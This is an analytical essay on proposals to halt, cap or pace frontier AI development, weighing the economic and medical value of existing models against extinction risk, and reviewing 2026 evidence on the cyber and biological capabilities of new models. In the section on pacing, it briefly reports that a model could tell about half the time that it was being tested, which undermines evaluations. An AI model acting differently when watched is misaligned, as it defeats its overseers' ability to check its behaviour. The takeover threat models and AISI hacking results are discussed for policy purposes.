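# Halting or capping frontier AI while keeping the benefits of lesser systems: the policy choice and the bargaining over it

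## What would be stopped and what would be kept

Proposals to halt or limit frontier AI would have governments or companies stop or restrict the development of the most capable general-purpose AI systems. Their proponents usually fear that a later system could escape human control or do irreparable harm. Campaigners, researchers, legislators and the heads of some AI companies have made such proposals since 2023, but they disagree about how much AI to keep. A few would give up general-purpose AI altogether. Most would leave today's models in use, and many would also let developers keep building single-purpose tools, or general models somewhat stronger than today's.

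80,000 Hours (2026), a non-profit that gives career advice, observes that many people who hear "slow down AI" picture someone shutting down ChatGPT. They will therefore judge a limit by the loss of ChatGPT, which most of the proposals would not cause.

### Basic terms

The AI models at issue are neural networks, which contain billions or trillions of adjustable numbers called weights. In *Keep the Future Human* (2025), the cosmologist Anthony Aguirre describes *training* as repeatedly adjusting these weights so that the network scores better at some task. *Inference* is running the finished model. When someone types a question into a chatbot, the company's chips do inference with weights that training produced months earlier. A government can therefore forbid a training run and still allow inference, and most of the proposals below depend on that difference.

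A *FLOP* is one arithmetic operation on a chip, and the size of a training run is the number of FLOP it uses. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) estimate that training DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model of early 2025, took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Lawmakers can write a number like this into a rule more easily than a level of capability, but it is an imperfect stand-in for capability. 80,000 Hours compares a limit on computing power to a limit on the fuel a car may use, since a car with a more efficient engine can go faster on the same tank.

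A *frontier system* is a general-purpose model at or near the highest capability of its time. OpenAI's GPT-4 was a frontier system in March 2023 but no longer is in 2026. A *narrow system* does one kind of task, such as predicting protein structures or driving a car, and needs retraining before it can do another. Narrow systems can still be very capable, and programs that can only play chess or Go beat every human at those games. Aguirre therefore attributes the danger to the combination of high autonomy, broad generality and high intelligence, not to skill alone.

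*Superintelligence* is AI substantially better than humans at all cognitive tasks. Proposals to prevent it assume some *danger level*, the capability at which a system could cause a catastrophe from which humanity could not recover. Nobody knows what that level is. A *lesser system* is anything below the level that a given party thinks dangerous, whether it is an existing general model, a moderately stronger one or a narrow tool. Two negotiators who both promise to protect lesser systems can therefore mean different systems.

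### Six options, from strict to loose

On the day after each option came into force, a user, a company and a researcher would stand roughly as follows.

| Option | User | Company | Researcher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shutdown | Loses chatbots and coding assistants; keeps navigation, spam filters and the like | Takes general models out of its products; may still sell narrow systems | Works on narrow systems and theory; runs no experiments on general models |
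| Halt | Notices no change | Sells the models it has and builds products on them; trains no stronger successor | Studies existing general models; trains no stronger ones |
| Cap | Notices no change at first; may later get new models up to the ceiling | Trains what it likes below the ceiling | Works freely below the ceiling |
| Narrow systems only | Keeps existing chatbots; new releases are single-purpose tools | Moves its development budget to fields such as drug design or driving | Builds specialised models of any strength, but no new general ones |
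| Pacing | Gets stronger models, but later | Trains larger models on a schedule or after passing checks | Works at the frontier, with more time to study each generation |
| No limit | Gets stronger models as fast as companies release them | Decides for itself when to slow down | Faces no rule on what to train |

Hardly anyone asks for a *shutdown*, which would end both the development of general AI and the use of existing general models. Some activists do want governments to make companies destroy every general-purpose model they hold and never build another. The AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky came close to this in a March 2023 essay in TIME. He wanted an indefinite, worldwide moratorium on large training runs, with no exception for governments or militaries, and he wanted governments to close all the large clusters of AI chips. He did not ask OpenAI to delete GPT-4, but his plan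 would probably have taken most chatbots away, because companies run them on large clusters too. The only exception he could imagine was for systems trained purely on biology problems, without text from the internet, and he was ready to drop even that if it complicated matters.

A *halt* ends the training of more capable general models but leaves existing ones available. As 80,000 Hours describes it, companies could stop building anything more powerful tomorrow, and people would still use ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini exactly as they do today. Businesses could keep finding new uses for these models. Researchers would probably give up more than users, at least under the strict versions. Because better algorithms get more capability out of the same number of FLOP, Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute would forbid research towards stronger general models as well as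 large training runs.

A *cap* is a fixed ceiling on training compute or capability, and its effect depends largely on its height. The campaign group PauseAI (2024) set its ceiling at GPT-4. A model would cross it by having more than 10¹² parameters (roughly, the number of weights), using more than 10²⁵ FLOP in training, or having capabilities expected to exceed GPT-4's. A ceiling at the level of the best existing model amounts to a halt for the company that owns it, but rivals may still catch up. A higher ceiling leaves room for somewhat stronger general models. A lower one, such as the GPT-4 line, which is now far below the frontier, would bar companies from training from scratch the models they already sell. Aguirre would also cap the computation used to run a model, to keep AI from operating too fast. Users might well notice this limit because it would apply while they use the model.

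Under *narrow systems only*, developers may keep training without a ceiling as long as each new system serves one kind of task. This option is hard to rank by strictness because it rules out new general models that a cap would permit, even weak ones, but permits a superhuman protein model that a cap in FLOP might rule out. Most campaigners treat it as an exemption from a halt or a cap rather than a separate policy. PauseAI, for example, exempts image recognition for diagnosing cancer, and Yudkowsky makes a similar exception for biology. Aguirre's "Tool AI" is a broader category, because it can include general systems as long as people keep meaningful control of them.

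*Pacing* slows the growth of capability without stopping it. One method, which 80,000 Hours calls a speed limit, is a ceiling on training compute that governments raise slowly. Another is a series of checkpoints. A company builds freely until a model shows some dangerous ability, such as expert hacking, and must then prove that it can control the model before it makes a stronger one. Checkpoints are attractive because a company that can prove this quickly loses almost no time. But this is hard to prove by testing. Researchers who tested Astra, the model that OpenAI released in September 2026, found that it could tell about half the time that it was in a test, so its good behaviour in tests is poor evidence of how it behaves elsewhere. Also, by the time a checkpoint stops the work, the dangerous model already exists and thieves can steal it.

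80,000 Hours considers *no limit* to be more or less the present arrangement, in which companies race and the public trusts them to slow down if things become dangerous.

### From a six-month pause to prohibition or pacing

The demand for a limit first drew wide attention in March 2023 with *Pause Giant AI Experiments*, an open letter from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that Aguirre co-founded. More than 31,000 people have signed it. The letter called on all AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, publicly and verifiably, and on governments to impose a moratorium if the labs would not act. It said that this did not mean a pause on AI development in general. Labs were to spend the time making existing systems safer and more accurate, and society would enjoy a long "AI summer" with the systems it already had.

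At the end of that month, the Future of Life Institute's *FAQs about FLI’s Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) stated explicitly that the pause did not extend to systems already on the market. Because "more powerful than GPT-4" had no exact meaning, the institute suggested a threshold in training compute, which it considered a good proxy for power. It also conceded that the governance work it hoped for would take longer than six months. Yudkowsky had refused to sign the letter for much the same reason, as he thought making superhuman AI safe could easily take thirty years or more. The labs continued training despite the letter.

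The Future of Life Institute's one-sentence *Statement on Superintelligence* followed in October 2025. It calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that developers will do it safely and controllably, and strong public buy-in. These two conditions replaced the six-month term, and the target moved from the next model to a kind of system far beyond it.

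That change probably helped to widen the support. Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) names the Duke of Sussex, the political strategist Steve Bannon and the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton among the signatories, and the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter 65* describes them as the broadest group ever to sign an open letter about AI safety. But the sentence doesn't address what developers may build short of superintelligence. People who want every large training run to end tomorrow and people who would let companies release several more generations of models first can both sign it. The signatures are therefore good evidence of a shared fear of superintelligence, but much weaker evidence of agreement on a limit.

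In 2026 the demands divided, with some people calling for a legal ban and others, including Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, calling for pacing. *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can* (Miotti, 2026) argues that governments should act now rather than wait for another warning shot. In the United States, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar have proposed a permanent ban on superintelligence and a temporary pause on advanced development.

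Most advocates of a halt or cap would leave existing models in place. PauseAI writes in its *FAQ* that almost all existing AI, and most future AI, would remain legal under its proposal. But a ban's reach depends on how it defines superintelligence. In *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a summary of their bill, Sanders and Casar define it as any system that matches human performance across a broad range of tasks, a far lower bar than the one in the 2025 statement. They would ban deployment as well as development. They announced the bill on the day OpenAI released Astra, a model that the company's president thought might qualify as artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly human-level AI), according to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026). Read literally, their ban might therefore take away a model that people already use.

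### Three kinds of party

Much of the disagreement over these options comes from where the parties place the danger level, so it helps to sort the parties that way.

A *near-danger party* thinks that danger begins at or near the capability of today's best models. Some who hold this view would tolerate the existing models and refuse the next ones, while the activists who want companies to destroy their models would refuse both. Yudkowsky argued in TIME that nobody can calculate in advance what happens at which capability, so a lab might cross a critical line without noticing. If he is right, a party can oppose the next model without believing that it will be catastrophic, as long as it doubts that anyone could tell beforehand.

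A *far-danger party* regards lesser systems as safe, or safe enough, and fears superintelligence. PauseAI holds that current models pose no existential threat and that most of the next ones probably won't either, but that developers will eventually build one that does if they keep making stronger systems. Aguirre is also a far-danger party, although he would stop sooner, before AGI. "Near" and "far" refer to capability, not time. Someone can think the danger level is far above today's models and still expect companies to reach it within two years.

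A *sceptical party* sees little danger of this kind at any level. Axios reports one version of this view, in which predictions of doom are themselves a form of hype for the AI industry and society should attend to the technology's effects on a human scale. Such a party has no reason to give up stronger systems for fear of losing control of them, but may have other reasons to do so. Scher and colleagues point out that a halt would also reduce the risks of mass unemployment and instability between states, and that people might support one on those grounds without worrying about an AI takeover.

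These labels describe what a party believes, which does not settle what it will do. The leaders of a company may fear superintelligence and train the next model anyway because, as 80,000 Hours notes, a company that holds back gives its rivals time to win over its customers, investors and best researchers. The three beliefs also lead to different positions on limits. A near-danger party will press for at least a halt, a far-danger party would like to build models beyond today's that stay below the danger level, and a sceptical party needs a reason to accept any limit. Which limits, if any, could all three accept?

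## The economic value of lesser systems and the cost of forgoing stronger ones

A party's loss from accepting a limit depends on how much the permitted systems are worth to it and how much the forbidden ones would have added. Nobody knows either figure well. Economists can study how people use existing models, but most claims about stronger ones are forecasts, often from the people building them.

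### What existing models are worth

An estimate of what AI would add to the economy if models never improved would help in judging a halt. *Estimating AI productivity gains from Claude conversations* (Tamkin and McCrory, 2025) offers one. Tamkin and McCrory had Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, read 100,000 anonymised conversations with its users and estimate how long each task would have taken a competent professional without AI and how long the user actually spent. By these estimates, the average task would have taken about 90 minutes without AI, and using Claude shortened it by about 80%.

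To get from single tasks to the whole economy, they added up the savings and weighted each task by its share of the national wage bill:

gain in labour productivity = sum over all tasks of (share of wages) × ln(time without AI ÷ time with AI)

For a task that falls from 90 minutes to 18, the logarithm of the speedup is about 1.6. If that task accounts for 1% of all wages, speeding it up makes the average hour of work about 1.6% more productive. Tamkin and McCrory counted no gain for tasks that did not appear in the conversations, and assumed the entire US economy would adopt such systems over ten years. Under these assumptions, labour productivity growth rises by 1.8 percentage points a year, which would double its rate since 2019. Software developers account for 19% of the gain, while restaurants, construction and retail contribute much less.

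This figure probably overstates what people gained from the models of 2025. The conversations do not show how much time people spent afterwards checking and repairing Claude's work, and people probably bring Claude the jobs it is good at. Randomised trials have usually found smaller savings, and Tamkin and McCrory cite results of 56%, 40%, 26%, 14% and less than zero. They also compared Claude's estimates with the recorded completion times of 1,000 software tasks. Claude ranked the tasks by length almost as well as the developers had (a correlation of 0.44 against 0.50), but this only tests whether Claude can tell how long software work takes, not how much of that time it saves.

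The estimate also counted every attempted task as a success. Anthropic later used two million transcripts from November 2025 to examine how often Claude succeeds. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic cuts AI productivity forecasts in half*, Claude saves more time on complex tasks but fails at them more often, and the company cut its forecast roughly in half. The new forecast adds a little under one percentage point a year to productivity growth, which would make the economy about 9% more productive after a decade.

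Even the halved figure is far above the best-known low estimate. In 2024 the economist Daron Acemoglu used much the same method and concluded that AI would raise total factor productivity, the output from a given amount of labour and capital, by no more than about 0.7% over ten years. On that measure, Tamkin and McCrory's result is about 11% over ten years before the correction and between 5% and 6% after it. Acemoglu's estimate is lower because he assumed that firms would find it profitable to use AI for under 5% of tasks within the decade, and that it would cut labour costs on those tasks by about a quarter. He based the figure for savings on experiments with early language models, so his estimate is now mainly of historical interest.

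I estimate from this evidence a gain of about one percentage point of growth a year for a decade, though the true figure could be much higher or lower. Companies have released stronger models since November 2025, so a halt that began in late 2026 would leave people with a somewhat larger gain.

### Why the value could keep growing after a halt

Tamkin and McCrory warn that their calculation is not a forecast, because it holds AI's abilities fixed for ten years and they expect rapid improvement. Under a halt, that assumption would be nearly true. Their estimate then describes a world in which nobody trains a stronger model but firms spend a decade adopting existing ones, so most of the benefit would arrive after the halt began.

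Firms would also learn to use the models better. At present AI speeds up some parts of a job and leaves others untouched, so the untouched parts take up a growing share of the time. A home inspector may write reports faster with AI but must still drive to the house. Software developers write and debug code much faster, but Tamkin and McCrory see no meaningful use of AI for supervising other engineers. Firms can remove some of these bottlenecks by reorganising. If developers write code faster, for example, a company can change its meetings and code reviews so that it also ships the code faster. The large gains from electrification, computing and the internet came from reorganising production in this way, and the 1.8-point estimate doesn't include any gains of this kind.

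Better products built on an unchanged model would help too. Anthropic (2026) reports that in November 2025 the share of conversations in which people worked with Claude, rather than handing a task over, rose by five percentage points to 52%. The company suggests that new features such as file creation and persistent memory may have caused the shift. Under most versions of a halt, developers could keep adding such features.

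These gains are limited because a fixed set of models can speed up a given task only so far. Once every firm has adopted the models and reorganised, productivity stays at its higher level but goes back to growing at the old rate, unless the models also speed up science and invention, which the calculation leaves out. People who want stronger systems hope those systems would raise the growth rate permanently, or at least for much longer. If they are right, the yearly cost of a halt is small at first and grows the longer the halt lasts.

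### What a halt forgoes

The largest claimed benefits of stronger AI are medical. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) says he believes AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years and greatly speed up economic growth. He adds that his father died of a disease for which doctors found a cure a few years later. His 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace* similarly described a century of scientific progress in a decade.

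About 170,000 people die every day (Bostrom, 2026, *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*), or about 62 million a year. If stronger AI would eventually prevent nearly all of these deaths, each year of delay would mean nearly that many lives lost, which is a rough upper bound. The true figure is probably much lower, because some cures may never come, others may come without stronger AI, and new drugs still have to pass clinical trials and reach patients.

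Amodei does not say how much of the benefit requires systems beyond today's, though the choice between a halt and the looser options depends heavily on this. A cap somewhat above the present frontier, with an exemption for narrow biological models, might keep a good share of the medical gains, while a halt that also covered biological models might lose most of them. Amodei also runs a company that would sell the stronger systems, so his timetable calls for some caution. But he does not treat the benefits as a reason to refuse all delay, and he thinks an extra year or two spent on making models safer could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong.

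Investors would also lose from a halt, because they have paid for data centres and chips partly in the expectation of stronger models. They would lose less than they have spent, since the same chips can run existing models for paying customers. Adding this loss to the medical and growth benefits above would count it twice. The money is gone whether or not a halt follows, so society loses the value of the future models, which those benefits already include. The owners would still lose wealth, and will resist a halt for that reason. If enough of them lost it at once, the result might be the recession that Bostrom lists among the ways a pause could do harm.

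### The costs of restraint itself

Even people who doubt that stronger AI would bring cures may lose a lot from a limit. Carlsmith (2026), who works at Anthropic but writes only for himself, favours restraint but also sets out its drawbacks in *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*. He argues that safety work takes time, and that developers will fail if they need more time to make the next generation of AI safe than competition allows. In his view, anyone who admits this could happen but opposes all restraint has no plan for that case except to die. He therefore wants governments and companies to "build the brakes" now, so that they can slow down if stronger evidence of danger arrives.

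Carlsmith is much less sure about restraint in practice. His greatest worry is that an international regime would concentrate power. Stopping everyone, which he calls red-lighting, is easier than green-lighting, which also lets development resume once it is safe. Green-lighting requires an institution to examine and approve new systems. Countries could hardly run it together without sharing algorithms and other secrets, and they may end up with a single central project. Carlsmith thinks a regime should probably include green-lighting, even though it is the form of restraint most likely to centralise AI.

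Surveillance is a related drawback. Large clusters of chips are fairly easy to find, but algorithmic research needs only people and some computing power, and Carlsmith considers it much harder to monitor. A government enforcing the research ban proposed by Scher and colleagues would need to know what individual scientists are working on. Bostrom fears that a control apparatus built for this purpose could push the future toward totalitarianism. Capping only training runs would require less intrusion but would let algorithms keep improving.

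A leading country that holds back while others continue also loses some of its lead. Carlsmith worries about unwisely ceding ground to authoritarian states in this way. Amodei shares the worry and presents pacing as a way to gain time without giving up the lead of the United States. The size of this loss depends almost entirely on which other countries accept the limit. If every country with advanced AI halted together, the leader would keep its position for a while but could not extend it.

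Finally, if chips and algorithms improve while a limit stops anyone from training a larger model, ending the limit could cause a sudden jump in capability. Researchers call this an *overhang*. Carlsmith and Bostrom both add that people would then meet much stronger systems without having lived with the intermediate ones. Despite these drawbacks, Carlsmith concludes that a wiser civilisation would use a good deal of restraint as it approached very powerful systems. He thinks this restraint would justify the delay in benefits, but leaves open whether real governments could do it well.

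### Jones: growth against the risk of extinction

Two models are attempts to estimate how much risk is worth taking for the benefits of AI. Each assumes a single decision-maker for all humanity, and so leaves out rivals, cheating and the need to bargain.

Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, starts with a planner who can run an advanced AI for T years. During that time, consumption per person grows at a rate *g*, but each year humanity also faces a probability δ of extinction. Afterwards the survivors keep the consumption they have reached for ever. The planner chooses T to make the following as large as possible:

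e^(−δT) × u(c₀e^(gT))

The first factor is the probability of surviving. The second is the yearly utility, or well-being, of a person whose consumption has grown from c₀ for T years. Utility has the form

u(c) = ū + c^(1−γ)/(1−γ), or ū + ln c when γ = 1

with the utility of being dead set to zero. The number γ measures the curvature of utility, that is, how quickly additional consumption loses its value. When γ is 1, every doubling of consumption adds the same amount of well-being, without end. When γ is above 1, utility can never exceed the ceiling ū, no matter how rich people become.

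The planner should keep running the AI until the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption, equals *g*/δ. Jones estimates that a year of life in the United States today is worth about 6 years of consumption, since it is valued at around $250,000 and a person consumes around $40,000 a year. This ratio rises as people get richer, because they have more to lose and less use for additional money.

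Suppose that AI brings 10% growth and a 1% yearly risk of extinction. Then *g*/δ is 10, and the planner stops when the value of a year of life has risen from 6 to 10. With γ = 1, the value rises so slowly that the planner runs the AI for 40 years, making everyone 55 times richer and accepting a one-in-three chance of ending humanity. With γ = 2, the value reaches 10 when consumption has grown by only 57%, so the planner stops after four and a half years, at a total risk of 4%. If the yearly risk is 2%, *g*/δ is 5, which is below the starting value of 6, and it is best never to start. Jones says that he made up the two risk figures. The answer is very sensitive to them, and nobody can tell a 1% yearly risk from a 2% one.

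In a second model Jones avoids this problem by asking how large a one-time risk would be worth taking. Without AI, consumption grows by 2% a year and 1% of people die each year, so life expectancy is 100 years. With AI, consumption grows by 10% a year, or jumps at once to infinity (a "singularity"). AI may also halve the death rate, which doubles life expectancy to 200 years. The largest acceptable risks of extinction are:

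| Curvature of utility | 10% growth | 10% growth and longer lives | Infinite consumption | Infinite consumption and longer lives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| γ = 1.01 | 35% | 57% | 93% | 95% |
| γ = 2 | 4.9% | 29% | 7.1% | 30% |
| γ = 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% | 2.6% | 27% |

With γ at 2 or 3, even infinite wealth justifies only a small risk of extinction, because it cannot raise anyone's utility above the ceiling ū. Longer lives do not lose value as people get richer, because they come from reducing the chance of dying, which extinction increases. Anyone who accepts γ of 2 or more, as Jones seems inclined to, should therefore care much more about what stronger AI does for medicine than for incomes.

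Giving more weight to the future is not automatically an argument for caution, because it can raise the acceptable risk as well as lower it. With less discounting, the acceptable risk for infinite consumption alone falls from 7.1% to 3.1% when γ is 2, because there is a longer future to lose. If AI also halves mortality, the acceptable risk rises from 30% to 91%, because all future generations would live longer too. I find it hard to take the 91% as advice, and it depends on a welfare measure that adds up the well-being of everyone who will ever live.

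Jones's *The AI Dilemma* (2024) leaves out the possibility that a delay could make AI safer. Houlden's extension of the paper adds it, and after correcting an error in his code in August 2025, he found that some delay is best under certain assumptions.

### Bostrom: how long to wait

The philosopher Nick Bostrom made timing the central question. He compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for a disease that will otherwise kill the patient, since everyone now alive will die of something. He considers only people who already exist and leaves future generations for later work.

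Bostrom's simplest comparison is between launching superintelligence now and never launching it. Without it, people have an average of 40 years left. With it, he assumes that medicine could keep everyone's risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old, which gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If *x* is the probability that the launch kills everyone, launching increases life expectancy when (1 − x) × 1,400 > 40, or when *x* is below about 97%. This result depends heavily on the 1,400-year figure. If superintelligence added only 20 years of life, the threshold would be 33%.

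The timing model adds the option of waiting while researchers reduce the risk. Let p₀ be the risk of a launch today, r the rate at which safety work shrinks it, m₀ the yearly death rate before superintelligence and m₁ the rate after it. The best waiting time is then

t* = (1/r) × ln[p₀(m₀ + r)/(m₀ − m₁)]

or zero if the expression in square brackets is 1 or less. The numerator rises with the danger of launching now and the denominator with the number of lives that a successful launch would save each year. If safety work removes 10% of the remaining risk every year, Bostrom gets these waiting times:

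| Assumptions | 5% initial risk | 20% initial risk | 50% initial risk | 80% initial risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every year of life counts equally | Launch at once | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| Future years count 3% less per year | Launch at once | 2.6 years | 11.3 years | 15.8 years |
| Also, life becomes twice as good | Launch at once | Launch at once | 6.7 years | 11.1 years |
| Also, additional years of life have diminishing value | Launch at once | 1.1 years | 8.4 years | 12.5 years |

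In the model, long waits are best when the initial risk is high and safety work progresses at a moderate rate. If safety work achieves nothing, waiting is worth little, and if it works very fast, a short wait is enough. This matters for a halt because a halt might change how fast safety work progresses. Bostrom expects the fastest progress once developers have the dangerous system in front of them and can test it before release. He would therefore move quickly to that point and then pause for months or a few years, which he describes as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". Amodei would slow down earlier, since he thinks researchers can already learn a great deal from today's models about how AI goes wrong. If he is right, a halt at today's level would improve safety more than Bostrom expects. Bostrom's plan also works only if someone can stop development at the point where he wants to pause.

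People also differ in which launch date suits them best. On Bostrom's assumptions, old and ill people should prefer an earlier launch because they have less time to wait, and poor people should prefer one because they have less to lose. Giving priority to the worst-off would therefore shorten the delay. Jones finds something similar for poor people, because additional income would improve their lives the most.

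The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström replies in *Full speed ahead!* that leaving out future generations removes most of what is at stake in extinction, and that a disclaimer doesn't excuse publishing this half of the analysis first. He also doubts that the calculation reflects what living people want, and suspects that most would dismiss the idea of risking everyone's death in 2030 for a chance to live to 1,000. A surgeon needs the patient's consent, but Häggström finds no mention of consent in the paper he is criticizing. He would want a solid majority of the world's population to agree before anybody launched superintelligence.

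Readers made related objections under the online version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*. One pointed out that people want their children to have happy lives and want the world to continue, and that a count of healthy life-years captures neither wish. Another argued that, by the same reasoning, every earlier generation should have staked humanity's survival on a slim chance of immortality. Bostrom agreed that he would not endorse this view as the whole of ethics and called it one component of a more complex view. He added that people who want more time before superintelligence for their children's sake may want less for their parents' sake. A defender of the paper took falling birth rates worldwide as a sign that most people care mainly about those already alive.

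I think the objection about future generations is the strongest, because it attacks the premise the argument most depends on. The objection about consent is less decisive than it looks, because a halt would also impose a risk of death on old and ill people without their consent, and many of them might have preferred the gamble.

Another weakness of both models is that they treat a 10% chance that everyone dies as equal to the certain death of a tenth of the population. Jones notes that many people would judge extinction to be worse, which would lower the acceptable risk. The equivalence leads to a strange result in Bostrom's simplest comparison, where a launch certain to kill 96% of people would pass the test if the survivors lived for 1,400 years.

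### What changes if lesser systems deliver part of the benefit

Jones compares advanced AI with a world that has no AI, so in the terms used here he is judging a shutdown, not a halt or a cap. Bostrom finds that if specialised or less advanced AI reduced deaths before superintelligence arrived, the best wait before launching superintelligence would be longer. But he thinks a large and rapid improvement is unlikely, because new treatments need clinical trials and time to spread. His main results assume that today's death rate continues until launch.

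The effect of lesser systems on the acceptable risk is easy to work out. Let W₀ be welfare without any AI and W₁ welfare after stronger AI succeeds. The largest risk worth taking is 1 − W₀/W₁. Now suppose that lesser systems, without danger of their own, already deliver a fraction *f* of the gain from W₀ to W₁. Refusing the stronger system then leaves people with W₀ + f(W₁ − W₀), and the largest acceptable risk becomes

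(1 − f) × (1 − W₀/W₁)

A party that expects lesser systems to provide half of the total gain from AI should accept only half as much risk to get the rest as it would accept if they provided none. This holds in both Jones's second model and Bostrom's simple comparison.

Jones's numbers show which benefits matter. With γ = 2, the acceptable risk was 29% for a stronger AI that brings 10% growth and halves the death rate. The table gives the acceptable risk when lesser systems raise growth from 2% to 4%, when they deliver half of that fall in the death rate, and when they do both.

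| What lesser systems provide | Growth | Yearly death rate | Largest acceptable risk from stronger AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 2% | 1% | 29% |
| Faster growth only | 4% | 1% | 27% |
| Better medicine only | 2% | 0.75% | 18% |
| Both | 4% | 0.75% | 16% |

Doubling the growth rate hardly changes the answer, while the medical gain accounts for nearly all of the fall. The productivity gains in the Anthropic studies, about one percentage point of growth a year for a decade, would matter even less than the second row suggests. So the economic value of chatbots is a fairly weak reason to think that humanity can wait. Medical gains from lesser systems would be a much better reason, if those systems can deliver them. The 0.75% in the table is only an illustration, and an ambitious one, since it means raising life expectancy from 100 years to 133.

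Smaller medical gains can still change how long it is worth waiting. In the first row of Bostrom's waiting times, a 20% initial risk justified a delay of eight months. If lesser systems raised the average remaining life from 40 years to 50, the same formula would give a delay of two and a half years. This assumes that the improvement comes at once and that safety work continues at the same speed under the limit.

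A far-danger party would lose least from a limit that spares medical research. Exempting protein models and other biological tools could reduce the losses from waiting more than allowing developers to train a somewhat better general chatbot would, unless the general model turns out to be more useful for medical research.

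## Whether lesser systems are safe

The formula for the largest acceptable risk assumed that lesser systems bring benefits and pose no danger. People who call these systems safe can mean different things. Some mean that a lesser system could not cause a catastrophe whatever anyone did with it. Others accept that it could do great harm but trust its owner to prevent this. Still others mean that it does not help anyone build a dangerous system.

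A model can be safe in one of these senses and unsafe in another. A chatbot that could never hurt anyone directly might still write much of the code for a successor that could. A model that can break into company networks may do little damage while its owner filters requests, but a great deal once somebody publishes its weights.

### What existing models can do

AI companies publish a *system card* with each major model that compares its test results with danger thresholds the company set itself. On OpenAI's scale, High is the level below Critical. A model is Critical in cybersecurity if it can find unknown flaws in well-protected systems and exploit them without a person guiding each step, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI’s new Astra model can code better*. Anthropic's scale for biological and chemical weapons separates help with known weapons (CB-1) from help with new ones (CB-2).

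The ratings below come from OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) and from two later cards that Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, quotes at length in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* and *Fable and Mythos 5.2*.

| Model | Released | Cyberattacks | Biological and chemical weapons | AI research |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | July 2026 | High | High | Below High |
| GPT-6.2 Astra (OpenAI) | November 2026 | Critical | High | High |
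| Claude Mythos 5.2 (Anthropic) | November 2026 | Below the second tier | Below CB-2 | Below the threshold |

The two November models are probably closer in ability than their cyber ratings suggest. The research group Epoch AI found them about equal on its general capabilities index. But Anthropic reserves its second cyber tier for a model that can run whole operations by itself, invent new methods of attack and adapt to keep its access. The companies also interpret their own tests, and Mowshowitz complains that nobody outside Anthropic knows what result would have changed its mind.

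The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, provides independent evidence on hacking. It spent five months building Zero Energy, a simulated company network with strong defences and no deliberately planted weakness. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both models broke into the network in every completed run without human help, while GPT-5.6 Sol never did. Diario TI's *GPT-6.2 Astra supera la prueba de ciberataque más difícil del Reino Unido* adds that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded 12 times out of 12, and that AISI had expected no public model to succeed in 2026. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168.

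AISI had switched off the models' safeguards, and no human defenders were watching the network. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI’s hardened cyber range* (2026) adds that the network was smaller and simpler than a real company's, and that a configuration mistake gave the models a better starting position than AISI intended. An official at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre warned against reading the test as proof that AI can reliably break into any well-defended organisation. But he thought it possible, and perhaps likely, that the newest models could already break into some British ones by themselves. The Straits Times' *OpenAI models crack ‘hardest’ British cybersecurity test* reports that AISI regards its result as "a floor, not a ceiling", partly because the models used experimental methods that AISI had not seen before.

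The evidence on biological weapons is more mixed. In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under stricter protections because it could not rule out that the model would help a novice make such a weapon, TIME's *New Claude Model Prompts Safeguards at Anthropic* reported. In July 2026 Anthropic still placed Claude Opus 5 at CB-1, not CB-2. It had reached the same verdict on Mythos 5 in June, but called that judgment much less clear than before and thought that the model without its safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers.

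For Mythos 5.2, Anthropic gave teams of experts 16 hours to work on research problems that stand in for weapons work. In one scenario, 13 of the 16 participants said they could not have finished without the model. Graders estimated that reproducing the reports without it would take 15 working days, up from 8.4 days for an earlier model. Yet no report scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and the model often mistook small variations on existing work for new ideas. Outside testers disagreed about GPT-6.2 Astra. In its *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026), the biosecurity group SecureBio found mixed changes and no distinct step up in capability, while Sequitur Research found large improvements.

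A randomised trial gives some reason to doubt that such test results carry over to a real laboratory. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026), the non-profit Active Site assigned 153 novices to attempt a series of laboratory tasks with either the internet alone or the internet plus AI models. About 5% of the AI group completed the core series, against nearly 7% of the internet-only group, so the trial found no significant benefit. But the AI group did somewhat better on four of the five individual tasks, and a pooled estimate put its success rate at 1.4 times the other group's, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. These results make a very large benefit to novices unlikely, but not a moderate one. The trial also used models from mid-2025 and did not test trained biologists, the people Anthropic now worries about.

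None of this shows that an existing model could cause a catastrophe from which humanity could not recover. Breaking into one company's network and producing a weapons plan that experts consider infeasible both fall far short of that. A far-danger party can therefore still maintain that today's models are below the danger level, but the claim that no use of them could cause serious harm would be hard to defend.

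### Whether developers can contain them

Many people who call existing models safe are relying on the owners' safeguards. Anthropic, for example, sells one underlying model under two names. Fable is for the general public, and its *classifiers*, smaller programs that screen requests, block dangerous work in cybersecurity and most biology research. An older model answers the blocked requests. Mythos has looser safeguards, and organisations must apply for access.

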